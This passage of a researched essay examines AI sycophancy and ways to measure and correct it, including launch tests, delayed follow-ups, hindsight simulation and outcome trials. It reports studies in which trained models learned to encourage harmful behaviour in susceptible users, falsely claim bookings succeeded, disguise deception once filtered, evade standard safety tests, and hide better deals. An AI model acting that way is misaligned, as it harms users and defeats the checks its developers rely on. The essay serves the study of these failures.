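Results varied widely between models. With the added sentence, Meta's Llama 4 Scout blamed 77% of the blameless people, up from 38%, while GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 72% to 75%. A developer who counted only undeserved approval would have judged the change to Llama 4 Scout a success, because the model cleared only 8% of the people at fault. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* guards against this mistake by measuring whether a model accepts users' correct suggestions as well as whether it resists their wrong ones.

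### Counterweights and launch tests

Developers can also leave the ratings as they are and add another reward signal that counteracts flattery, as OpenAI believes its primary signal did before the April 2025 update. Sharma and colleagues created such a signal without retraining. They took the preference model Anthropic had used for Claude 2 and put a short exchange at the start of each conversation, with the user asking for truthful answers and the assistant agreeing. The preference model then scored each answer as a reply to someone who had asked for the truth.

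They tested it on 266 common misconceptions. A model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each, and a preference model picked the best. Using the ordinary preference model to pick made the answers more truthful, so it did not always favour flattery. The altered version did better, but both fell well short of an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the answers picked by the ordinary preference model were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for the ideal judge.

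Developers increasingly have a language model score answers against written criteria, which can also help correct for users' immediate ratings. But criteria that sound kind may reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, and trained a small Llama model to satisfy them. Criteria that emphasised one of these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that played it down. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes increased such agreement and sometimes reduced it, so the problem comes from particular criteria rather than from automatic judging itself.

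The final safeguard is a sycophancy test that can block a launch. OpenAI's process had no such test in April 2025. A pass mark is hard to set because current models do badly on many of these tests. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When a Reddit community had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models sided with that person in 51% of cases.

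Different tests can also give very different results for the same model. Yang and colleagues ran three on each of their finished models. When users pushed back against correct answers about mathematics and medicine, the sycophancy rate was between 43% and 68%. On matters of opinion, the models took the user's side 92% to 94% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. On the social behaviours in ELEPHANT, the rates were 74% to 87%. The ranking of models can also reverse. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic of the eight models in *Social Sycophancy*, but the most sycophantic in an earlier test built around factual questions. A developer that uses one test as a condition for release may therefore miss the kind of flattery its users will encounter. Several tests, each comparing the new version with the one it will replace, would be more informative than a single score.

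### Training against simulated users

The most worrying evidence against this view comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers with a thumbs up or down. After each round, the researchers trained the model on these ratings and sent the new version back to the simulated users.

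Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something destructive, such as take drugs again, and rated it well if it supported them, so it learned to encourage them. In another, a booking tool failed without users seeing the error. Users gave the chatbot poor ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

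The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users responsive to harmful encouragement. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, while the rest seemed independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour among the 2% and gave the others appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible, so other differences between the groups were enough for the model to treat them differently.

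A single flattery term can't correct for this. Suppose flattery raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 50 percentage points among 2% of users and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is one point. If the developer subtracts one point from the score of every flattering answer, the model still gains 49 points by flattering the users who respond to it. If everyone else mildly dislikes flattery, the average effect may be negative, and the developer will conclude there is nothing to correct. To catch the problem, the developer would have to estimate the effect separately for different kinds of user, and it may not know in advance which differences matter.

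Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They first mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training examples. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's results on standard safety tests. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. Filtering helped in several settings, but in the booking task it changed the form of the deception. The chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was harder for the filter to recognise as harmful.

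Launch tests did not reliably detect the damage either. Standard measures of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, even when harmful answers could win over all the simulated users. When only 2% of the simulated therapy users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original.

The experiment shows what repeated training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can do, but not how often it happens with real people. The researchers called one of their settings unrealistic, but they argue that the result matters if a small minority of real users reward harmful answers in this way. Meta and OpenAI have since trained on live users' reactions, with the needless goodbyes and excessive praise described earlier. The published averages can't show whether the models treated a small group of users differently.

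Assistants now receive information that would make such targeting possible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a profile of the user placed just before the question. A matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a personality also raised it, even when the personality was someone else's. A long stretch of impersonal text slightly lowered it. A launch test that uses blank accounts will therefore understate how much a model flatters people it has information about.

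Williams and his co-authors recommend that developers inspect answers to the kinds of conversation the model trained on. In the therapy setting, an automatic judge could recognise the harmful answers when shown them. But only the developer has those conversations, so an outside evaluator who relies on public tests may never see the harmful answers.

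## The view that users should be asked again later

A developer who wants to remove the effect of flattery from its ratings needs a separate measure of how useful the answers were. The most direct way to get one is to ask users after they have had time to act on the advice. People who hold this view still want the user to be the judge, but only once the user knows more. Someone who asked how to confront a flatmate can say two weeks later whether the conversation took place and whether the suggested wording helped.

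Even a short delay can give people new grounds for judging an assistant's help. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants rated conversations with an assistant immediately and again an average of 44 hours later, although the researchers obtained both ratings for only 71 of 182 conversations. In interviews, some participants said they had changed their minds after running the code, trying out the idea, or asking another person or model. Others had reconsidered the advice only because a Slack message or an article reminded them of it.

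### Follow-ups as a training signal

Anderson and colleagues argue that AI companies should offer at least one widely available opt-in mode that they train and test for long-term well-being. Users who agreed would get follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Companies would first use the replies to evaluate the assistant, and train on them only after checking that the replies measured the right thing. For research studies, Anderson and colleagues suggest established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction With Life Scale, alongside questions about the particular decision. The questions about the decision matter more for judging a single answer, since advice about a flatmate is unlikely to change how satisfied someone is with life.

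The paper gives the example of a user who repeatedly asks for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, it is reasonable to reply that the other person is probably just busy, but after several weeks of such replies the user may have put off looking at the situation honestly. Rating any single reply would not reveal this.

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal that could capture it, at very different costs:

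- **Markers in each reply.** The developer scores replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider the other person's perspective, or giving emotional support without endorsing the user's view. This is cheap, but someone has to check that the markers predict outcomes that matter.
- **Predicted outcomes.** The developer trains a model to estimate, partway through a conversation, how it will eventually turn out. Each reply can then receive a score long before the real result is known.
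- **Comparison of whole trajectories.** The developer compares entire courses of conversation and prefers those that ended with less regret or greater clarity. This costs most, because it needs a later report for every trajectory.

Even the cheap markers therefore depend on following up some users, because without later reports a developer can't tell whether the markers predict anything.

Critics object that responses to follow-ups would be biased and sparse, and that seeking them would encourage companies to collect intrusive data. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement is difficult, but reply that companies already train on engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives in the long run and which nobody audits. They ask for a minimal set of questions, with consent and privacy protections. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that not following up is neutral, but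 it doesn't establish that users' responses would be informative enough to train on.

Consent also affects who takes part. People who choose a mode that promises to challenge them probably care less for flattery than the average user, so the company would learn least about the users most affected by it. Privacy is a problem even with willing users, because the company has to keep a sensitive conversation linked to an account for weeks, and a follow-up notification about a divorce, for example, may appear on a screen that someone else can see.

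### When to ask and what to ask

Asking after a fixed interval is simple, but the question may arrive before the user knows how things turned out. The assistant could instead ask the user during the conversation when they expect to know the result, and follow up then. With a longer wait, though, people forget what the assistant told them, and other events affect the result. Regret can also change with time, so some researchers distinguish immediate from delayed regret, according to *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review of research on cancer patients' decisions about fertility. Asking once after a week and again after a few months would show whether a user's answer is stable.

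The first question should be "Did you act on the advice?", because someone who ignored it has learned little about its quality. When flattery amounts to advice to carry on as before, "What did you do?" would work better. A user who doesn't apologise because the assistant told him he had nothing to apologise for may not think of that as acting on advice.

The main question could be "Knowing what you know now, would you want the same advice again?" This wording separates the quality of the advice from luck. Someone who took a job on sensible advice and lost the job when the firm went bankrupt can regret what happened and still answer yes. The follow-up should show the assistant's original response so that the user judges that rather than a vague memory of it.

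Medicine has a ready-made questionnaire for part of this job. The Decision Regret Scale, which Brehaut and colleagues published in 2003, asks patients how far they agree with five statements about a decision, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* explains the scoring. The researcher subtracts 1 from each answer, multiplies by 25, reverses the two negative statements and averages the results, so that 0 means no regret and 100 the most. Here is how an invented user might score after changing jobs:

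| Statement | Answer | Regret points |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Agree (2) | 25 |
| I regret the choice that was made | Disagree (4) | 25 |
| I would go for the same choice if I had to do it over again | Neutral (3) | 50 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Strongly disagree (5) | 0 |
| The decision was a wise one | Agree (2) | 25 |
| **Average** | | **25** |

No standard cutoff exists, but researchers commonly treat a score above 25 as an important level of regret, according to *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*. This user's score is just short of that.

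The scale has drawbacks for judging an assistant. It measures regret about the decision, and a person can regret a decision without blaming the advice. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's official page, *Decision Regret Scale*, allows free use only if nobody profits from the scale or alters it, except to name the decision. A company that reworded the statements to ask about advice would break these terms and have to test its new version from scratch.

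Regret scores also tend to bunch at zero. In *Do patients regret having in-office vocal fold injections for glottic insufficiency?*, 61% of 136 patients reported no regret. A company comparing two versions of an assistant might find that most users of both score at the bottom of the scale, which would make the versions hard to tell apart. The patients' average score was about 15 on whether they would make the same choice again and about 7 on whether they regretted it, so asking users whether they would take the same advice again may be more sensitive than asking whether they regret it.

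The scale may work less well with new groups. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer related questions, with values near 1 showing high consistency. *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* gives earlier values of 0.81 to 0.92 for the scale, but *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy* reports only 0.40 in its own sample. Asking about regret can also affect the person who answers, as *Unexpected Outcomes of Measuring Decision Regret* (Oman, Durand and colleagues, 2022) reports of a breast cancer patient. A company that sends such questions to thousands of people after a divorce or a diagnosis should expect to upset some of them.

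### Two studies that went back to users

Two recent trials followed up people who had used a chatbot for a personal matter. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, recruited 254 adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned 121 to a 20-minute conversation with a chatbot and 133 to a survey alone. The chatbot, built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, identified a painful belief, such as "I'm not good enough", and questioned the evidence for it. Ordinary assistants tend to validate whatever a distressed user believes, and the researchers designed this one to resist that tendency.

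Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested an assistant that helps people prepare for a medical appointment. They randomly assigned 802 users of the Google Health app to either this assistant, which took them through steps on topics such as what to expect and which questions to ask, or a control chatbot that ran on the same model with minimal instructions.

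| | Breakup chatbot | Clinic-visit assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to the follow-up | Through Prolific, with payment | Notification in the app |
| Immediate replies | 203 of 254 people (80%) | 460 of 866 conversations (53%) |
| Later replies | 171 of 254 (67%) after 7 days; 173 of 203 (85%) after about a month | 95 of 866 (11%) after 14 days |
| Immediate result, against control | Would recommend it: 7.92 against 5.80 out of 10 | Felt prepared: 73.8% against 57.0% |
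| Later result, against control | Distress fell by 9.2 points against 3.7 after a week, and 9.8 against 7.3 after a month | Visit matched expectations: 78.3% against 69.2% |

In the breakup trial, people gave good immediate ratings to a chatbot that challenged their beliefs, and a week later they were doing better than the control group. But the control group had no conversation at all, so the trial can't show whether a chatbot that simply agreed with people would have helped as much. The advantage also shrank by more than half between the first week and the end of the month, mainly because the control group kept recovering.

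Menzel and colleagues measured participants' later distress, but did not ask them a week later whether they still thought the conversation had helped. The paper's main text presents rates of 55.7% and 22.8% as evidence that the difference in willingness to recommend the app lasted, but its appendix gives the same figures as the share of people who reported a sudden insight. The researchers asked participants only on the first day how likely they were to recommend the app.

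The clinic-visit trial has the opposite problem. Its follow-up questions were about the visit itself, but too few people replied. Of the 95 who did, 59 had seen a clinician, including only 13 from the control group. With groups of 46 and 13, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 40 percentage points or more, and an improvement that large was impossible because the control group was already at 69%. The loss of statistical significance after two weeks therefore isn't evidence that the assistant's clear advantage on the day had faded. Tan and colleagues had also changed the questions, from how prepared people felt to whether the visit matched what the chatbot had led them to expect. A follow-up meant to test an immediate rating should repeat at least one question in the same words.

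### Training on simulated hindsight

Real follow-ups take weeks and reach only some users. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), Liang and colleagues replace the wait with a simulated result. An immediate rating reflects the advice's **foresight value**, the benefit that the user expects after the conversation. The **hindsight value** is the benefit to expect according to a source that the conversation has not influenced. In simplified form:

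foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, such as "this television has 8K resolution", and U(s) is how well the user will fare if *s* is true. After the conversation, the user assigns *s* a probability b(s). A world model, which is a separate model that predicts outcomes, assigns it a probability w(s). The chatbot can raise b(s) by making a false claim, but it can't change w(s) as long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input.

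Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, but none of the three on offer has 8K. The researchers score a purchase without the required feature as −1 and no purchase as 0. A suitable purchase scores the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable set scores 1. If the chatbot falsely claims that the cheapest set has 8K and the shopper is 90% sure the claim is true, the foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. An honest answer leads to no purchase and scores 0, so training on foresight favours the lie. In hindsight, the lie scores −1 and the honest answer still scores 0, so training on hindsight favours honesty.

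The paper also shows mathematically that the evaluator's comparison becomes more accurate the further ahead they can see. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the evaluator sees N steps, what they have not yet seen can change the comparison by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty, out of a possible total of 10. The guarantee depends on later consequences counting for steadily less. But the most important consequence of a career change may arrive after several years, so a follow-up at one month could miss it.

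To train a chatbot this way, the researchers built simulated shops, restaurants and course catalogues. Each scenario had three options, each with a price and eight features, which only the chatbot could see. Llama-3.1-70B, a fairly large open model, played the customer, questioning the chatbot and choosing one option or none. The same model then supplied the result, which in the standard version was only whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. After seeing this result, it compared the service at two shops and picked the better one. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for each type of scenario and used them to train smaller Llama models, in some runs directly and in others through a preference model. They also trained chatbots on choices made before the result was known.

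Training one of the small models on immediate choices raised simulated satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. But true utility, the score for what the customer bought, fell to −0.71. Training on hindsight gave satisfaction of 0.41 and true utility of 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the small model simulated the results itself, so the method didn't depend on a very accurate world model.

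The shopping trial described earlier, with 200 people and ten scenarios, also measured what people bought and whether they kept it:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (choosing to return the item) | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People who gave the RLHS chatbot higher immediate ratings also tended to make better purchases. The other chatbot's immediate ratings had no significant relation to true utility. Immediate ratings may therefore become more reliable once a developer stops training on them, at least in this task.

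The experiment clearly demonstrates the mechanism, but it differs greatly from a follow-up on personal advice. Participants finished in about five minutes, so their hindsight came moments after the first rating. The researchers could also look up the result in a table, and no such table exists for whether someone should leave a partner. Without one, a world model would have to predict the result, and if it wrongly predicted that confrontations go well, then in every conversation training would reward advice to confront people.

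Simulated judges also supplied all the training choices. As a check, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority preferred the same shop as the model every time. That is reassuring for shopping, although ten matches out of ten would happen about 11% of the time even if the true agreement rate were 80%. On a standard test of how much a model's answers shift with the user's stated preferences, the original model scored 0.685, compared with 0.700 after ordinary training and 0.667 after RLHS, so most of this kind of sycophancy remained.

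Follow-ups with real users can also miss a failure that the paper reports. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight recommended one at $950 and didn't mention another at $770 that also had them. The simulated judge was told only whether the purchase met the requirement, so the chatbot wasn't penalized for hiding the better deal. Real users often have similarly limited information. Someone who is content with the therapist an assistant recommended will report that the advice was good, without ever hearing about the one who would have suited them better.

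### How many replies a comparison needs

A company comparing two versions of an assistant needs enough replies to distinguish a real difference from chance. Suppose users would later endorse 65% of one version's answers and 60% of the other's. The company accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. A standard formula gives the number of replies needed for each version:

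n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40] / (0.65 − 0.60)² ≈ 1,470

If 5% of users reply, the company must invite about 29,000 users for each version. At the clinic-visit trial's reply rate of 11%, it would need to invite about 13,400. If it also needs the people who reply to have reached the event in question, the number rises to about 21,600, because only 59 of the 866 conversations in that trial yielded such a person.

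These numbers are large for a university but small for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Detecting a big difference also takes far fewer replies. The invented novelists endorsed 65% of candid answers and 45% of flattering ones, a gap the company could detect with fewer than 100 replies per version. The company would need more replies if it wanted separate results for many kinds of conversation or user, because each comparison needs its own sample. A small group that responds strongly to flattery, like the 2% of simulated therapy users described earlier, would supply only about 30 of the 1,470 replies.

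### Who replies

Sending more invitations doesn't help if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose 10,000 users receive a follow-up and 60% of them endorse the advice, but endorsers reply at a rate of 8% and everyone else at 4%. The company then hears from 480 of the 6,000 endorsers and 160 of the other 4,000, so endorsement appears to be 75% (480/640). With ten times as many invitations, the company would get the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error. If disappointed users were more likely to reply, with the two rates reversed, endorsement would appear to be 43%.

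The bias matters less when a company compares versions, if it affects them equally. At the same reply rates, a version with 65% true endorsement would appear to have 79%, ahead of the other's 75%. But changing the assistant can also change who replies. Suppose a candid version has 65% true endorsement and a flattering one has 45%. With either version, 8% of users who endorse the advice reply. Disappointed users reply at 4% after candid advice but 1.5% after flattery, perhaps because they are embarrassed at having believed it. The flattering version then appears slightly better, with 81% apparent endorsement to the candid version's 79%.

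A high response rate limits how wrong the result can be. If 67% of users reply, as in the first follow-up of the breakup trial, and 60% of them endorse the advice, true endorsement must lie between 40% and 73%, whatever the others think. With an 11% response rate and the same 60%, it could lie anywhere from 7% to 96%. A company could therefore pay a small random sample of users to answer, and use their answers to check an unpaid survey sent to everyone else. If the paid sample showed that endorsers were twice as likely as others to answer the unpaid survey, the company could halve that survey's odds of endorsement, for example from 3 to 1 (75%) to 1.5 to 1 (60%). The breakup trial shows that payment can bring high response rates, though its participants had already signed up for research and were used to answering surveys.

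### Crediting one answer for a late result

A user's later verdict may also reflect things other than what the assistant did. In the breakup trial, distress among people who had talked to the chatbot fell by 9.8 points within a month, and many of them might reasonably have credited it with their recovery. But distress in the control group fell by 7.3 points, so about three-quarters of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. A user who is asked "Did it help?" can't know how they would have felt without the conversation. Regret has other causes as well. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale* found that patients who reported high regret were more likely to be in poor physical and mental health.

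Random assignment, as with the invented novelists, solves this problem when a company compares whole versions of an assistant, but it doesn't show which answer to reward. For example, a user may have had forty conversations with the assistant about their marriage, and talked to friends in between, before leaving it and giving a single follow-up reply.

One option is to count a result only when the user attributes it to the assistant. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how assistants may disempower their users, applied such a rule to real conversations. An automatic grader recorded regret about an action only if the user linked both the action and the regret to the assistant, for example by complaining that an email it wrote had backfired. A remark about a terrible decision last week did not count, nor did an action taken before the conversation. The rule avoids blaming the assistant for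 unrelated problems in a user's life. But a user whom the assistant flattered into a decision may remember it as entirely their own idea, and the rule would miss that case.

Models that predict eventual outcomes can also be used to divide the credit. Suppose such a model gives a conversation a 50% chance of later endorsement at the start, 65% after the assistant's first reply and 40% after its second. The first reply earns 15 points and the second loses 25. If the user later endorses the advice, that result adds the remaining 60 points. The scores always add up to the final result minus the starting estimate, so the assistant can't increase its total by raising the estimate halfway through. Anderson and colleagues note that this kind of scoring helps to assign credit but doesn't settle what the assistant should aim for. The predictor also has to learn from the people who answered the follow-ups.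 If disappointed users rarely respond, it will overestimate how well flattering answers turn out, and that error will affect every reply it scores.

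## The view that advice should be checked against outcomes

A user can be content with bad advice for years. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how to get her deposit back, and it replies that her landlord is probably entitled to keep it. She may be grateful for a clear answer and still say three months later that it helped, because she never learns that she was legally entitled to the deposit. Asking her again can't reveal the mistake if nobody has told her this. People who hold this view therefore check what happened to the user's problem, such as whether the deposit came back, the rash cleared up or the interview led to an offer. Liang and colleagues used a true-utility score that worked this way, rating what shoppers bought rather than how they felt about it.

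Outcomes are an appealing check on flattery because praise doesn't directly affect them. If an assistant praises a tenant's draft letter to her landlord, she may think better of its answer, but the praise won't persuade the landlord to pay.

### What a developer would have to record

To check advice against outcomes, the developer needs to know what the advice was, whether the user followed it, what happened, and what would have happened otherwise. The advice has to be definite enough to follow. If an answer lists six options and recommends none, the developer can't credit it for the one the user picked. The developer should also decide in advance which result to look for and when, or it could count almost any advice as a success by waiting until something good happened.

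Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same person with different advice. The developer has to estimate it from a comparison group of similar users who received other advice, and random assignment is the most reliable way to make the groups similar. Suppose 2,000 tenants ask about their deposits. The assistant advises a random half to send a formal letter that cites the law, and the other half to ask the landlord again politely. These figures are invented:

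| Advice and response | Tenants | Got the deposit back |
|---|---|---|
| Advised to send a letter, and sent it | 750 | 570 (76%) |
| Advised to send a letter, but did not | 250 | 80 (32%) |
| Advised to ask again | 1,000 | 500 (50%) |

Comparing the tenants who sent the letter with those who ignored the advice suggests that the letter raised the chance of success by 44 percentage points. That is far too much, because people who send formal letters are also more likely to have kept their receipts and to persist. The fair comparison is between everyone advised to send a letter, of whom 65% succeeded, and everyone advised to ask again, of whom 50% did. Being given the advice was therefore worth 15 points. The developer can then estimate what following it was worth:

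effect of following = (difference in success between the groups) / (difference in the share who took the step)

This is 15 / 0.75 = 20 points, assuming that nobody in the second group sent a letter and that the advice made no difference to tenants who ignored it.

A developer can ethically run such a comparison only between answers it has reason to think are acceptable. It can't, for example, tell a random half of people with chest pain that they are fine. So the method is better suited to choosing between two reasonable pieces of advice than to measuring the harm done by the worst flattery.

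### A trial of personal advice in the UK

The largest of the recent trials comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In July 2025, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population for *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025). Each had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their own health, career or relationships, but a randomly chosen control group, about one person in nine, talked about a hobby or interest.

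The other eight groups used versions of GPT-4o that differed in whether the instructions stressed safety, whether they called for specific and actionable advice, and whether the model had personal details about the user. A second model checked every message and blocked any that seemed harmful. Without this check, 22 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful message.

About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later, for higher hourly pay than in the first session. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. People were not noticeably more cautious when the advice had larger consequences. Even among those who had described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed it. Giving the model personal details raised the share who said they had followed the advice from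 73.6% to 77.7%.

To measure well-being, the researchers combined ten questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life into a single score. Immediately after the conversation, the people who had discussed a problem were slightly worse off than the hobby group, by 0.09 on this scale. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04), which was indistinguishable from zero. The two groups also gave similar answers when asked whether the advice they had followed had made them feel better.

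In these results, talking to GPT-4o about a personal problem did no more for people's general well-being than talking to it about a hobby, but that doesn't show the advice was bad. The hobby group also received advice from a chatbot, and no group in the trial went without one. The researchers also measured how people felt rather than whether their problem was solved. Someone who asked about insomnia and then slept better would have improved on the sleep questions, but the combined score mixed those with nine other questionnaires.

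Suppose the advice solved the problem for one extra person in ten and raised that person's well-being by 0.3 on the same scale. The average would rise by only 0.03, which is within the interval the trial reported, so the trial could not have ruled out this benefit. Yet helping one in ten people with a real difficulty would be a considerable achievement for a 20-minute conversation.

The trial also shows how comparing people who follow advice with people who don't can mislead. Those who followed advice about their problems gained 0.11 more in well-being at follow-up than those who ignored it. In the control group, which got advice about hobbies, the corresponding figure was 0.17. Without that control group, the first result would have looked like evidence that the advice about problems worked. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change something in their lives may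 be more likely to follow advice and more likely to feel better afterwards.

In an exploratory analysis, an automatic grader's overall sycophancy score did not predict whether people followed GPT-4o's advice, but the flattery component did. People were more likely to have followed advice from conversations in which GPT-4o flattered them more. The researchers did not vary flattery at random, so this may be because users who invite compliments are also more inclined to take suggestions. If flattery does make people more likely to follow advice, its effect on outcomes will depend on whether the advice is good.

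The 75.6% figure is based on what people said they had done. A smaller experiment observed the decision itself and found no clear effect of advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which participants were entered in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided without discussing it. The study included 572 people, counting the human advisers.

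Participants rated the chatbot's advice much higher in quality than the human advice, by 0.89 standard deviations. They decided to give £25.80 on average after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the evidence for no effect was only weak to moderate, so the chatbot may have reduced donations somewhat. A company that saw only the quality ratings would have expected a much larger difference between the two advisers than the decisions showed.

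### Trials that measure life as a whole

A trial of a purpose-built app had more encouraging results. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to use Flourish, a well-being app with a chatbot called Sunnie, or to wait until the study ended. The app group was asked to use it at least twice a week for six weeks. By the end, the app group reported more positive feelings than the waiting group, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their loneliness fell faster, and their resilience and sense of belonging improved. Their mindfulness and general flourishing held steady while those of the waiting group declined. Depression, anxiety, stress and negative feelings did not change significantly.

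These benefits don't contradict the British trial, because the comparison groups were so different. The students on the waiting list received no new attention, and Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement could have come from feeling supported or expecting to improve. Flourish also combines conversations with journaling, exercises, badges, weekly reports and encouragement to do things like compliment someone, so its trial can't isolate the effect of the conversations, much less of one answer. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares. An independent replication would make the findings more convincing.

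Researchers can also test the effects of assistants by taking them away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce this. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for a day, by 0.10 standard deviations, and spent time with more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Their emotional state and broader well-being did not differ significantly from those of the one-day group.

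Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without ChatGPT they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. So the effect may have little to do with the quality of the answers. For example, if an assistant correctly explains a tax form, the user can file it on time without phoning her brother. In a trial that measured loneliness, the call she didn't make would count against the assistant, even though it gave her the help she asked for.

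*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Users who kept up more intense or personal engagement tended to report lower well-being and less time with other people. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to use a companion for a year, and people with little company may turn to a chatbot for that reason. The abstention experiment is better evidence that using AI can cause loneliness, though it covers only a few weeks and mostly a different kind of use.

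Studying advice over a longer period doesn't by itself show researchers whether the advice is good. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with an assistant on five consecutive days. They studied how close users felt to the assistant, how much they relied on it and how much they were willing to tell it. To judge the advice, a researcher would also need to know, for example, whether the boundary someone had set with a parent held, or whether two estranged friends were speaking again.

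### Satisfied students and satisfied patients

A well-designed study in education found that satisfaction and results diverged. In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) used records of 10,534 students and 421 teachers at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in required courses. They focused on introductory calculus, where all students followed the same syllabus and took the same exams. Each professor graded one question for all students, so a lenient teacher could not inflate the marks of his own class. Students then had to take further courses in mathematics, science and engineering, regardless of their earlier grades or intended major.

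Calculus professors whose students did well in the exam received better student evaluations, but on average their students did worse in later courses. The professor whose students did worst in later courses ranked sixth in student evaluations. Students of less experienced teachers without doctorates tended to get better marks in calculus and worse ones afterwards. Carrell and West conclude that students reward higher grades in the first course and punish teaching that produces deeper learning.

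The study also gives a reason for caution about replacing ratings with outcomes. The calculus exam was an objective outcome, but professors whose students did better on it also tended to get better evaluations. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked seventh for exam results. A teacher who knows the exam in advance can prepare students for its questions and neglect what they will need next year. An assistant that learns from early outcomes could make a similar mistake. A developer who checks after a week whether a user's argument with her flatmate has stopped may reward advice to give in, even if the flatmate's behaviour gets worse over the following months.

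The result has limits. An earlier, 2008 version of Carrell and West's paper covered more subjects and reached a weaker conclusion, that evaluations predicted later achievement poorly across all subjects. The pattern of good initial results followed by worse ones came from mathematics. Other explanations are possible, such as students working harder after a poor mark in calculus, which would make their first professor look better than he was. The setting, a selective military academy with classes of about 20, also differs in many ways from an ordinary university, and even more from a conversation with a chatbot.

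A much-cited medical example is weaker evidence. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) analysed survey data on 51,946 American adults, who had scored their health care out of ten and reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. It compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied, adjusting for differences including age, income, insurance, illness and previous use of care. In the following year, the most satisfied patients had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission and 9% higher spending on prescription drugs. Among the 36,428 people included in the mortality analysis, who were followed for an average of 3.9 years, the most satisfied had a 26% higher risk of dying (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%).

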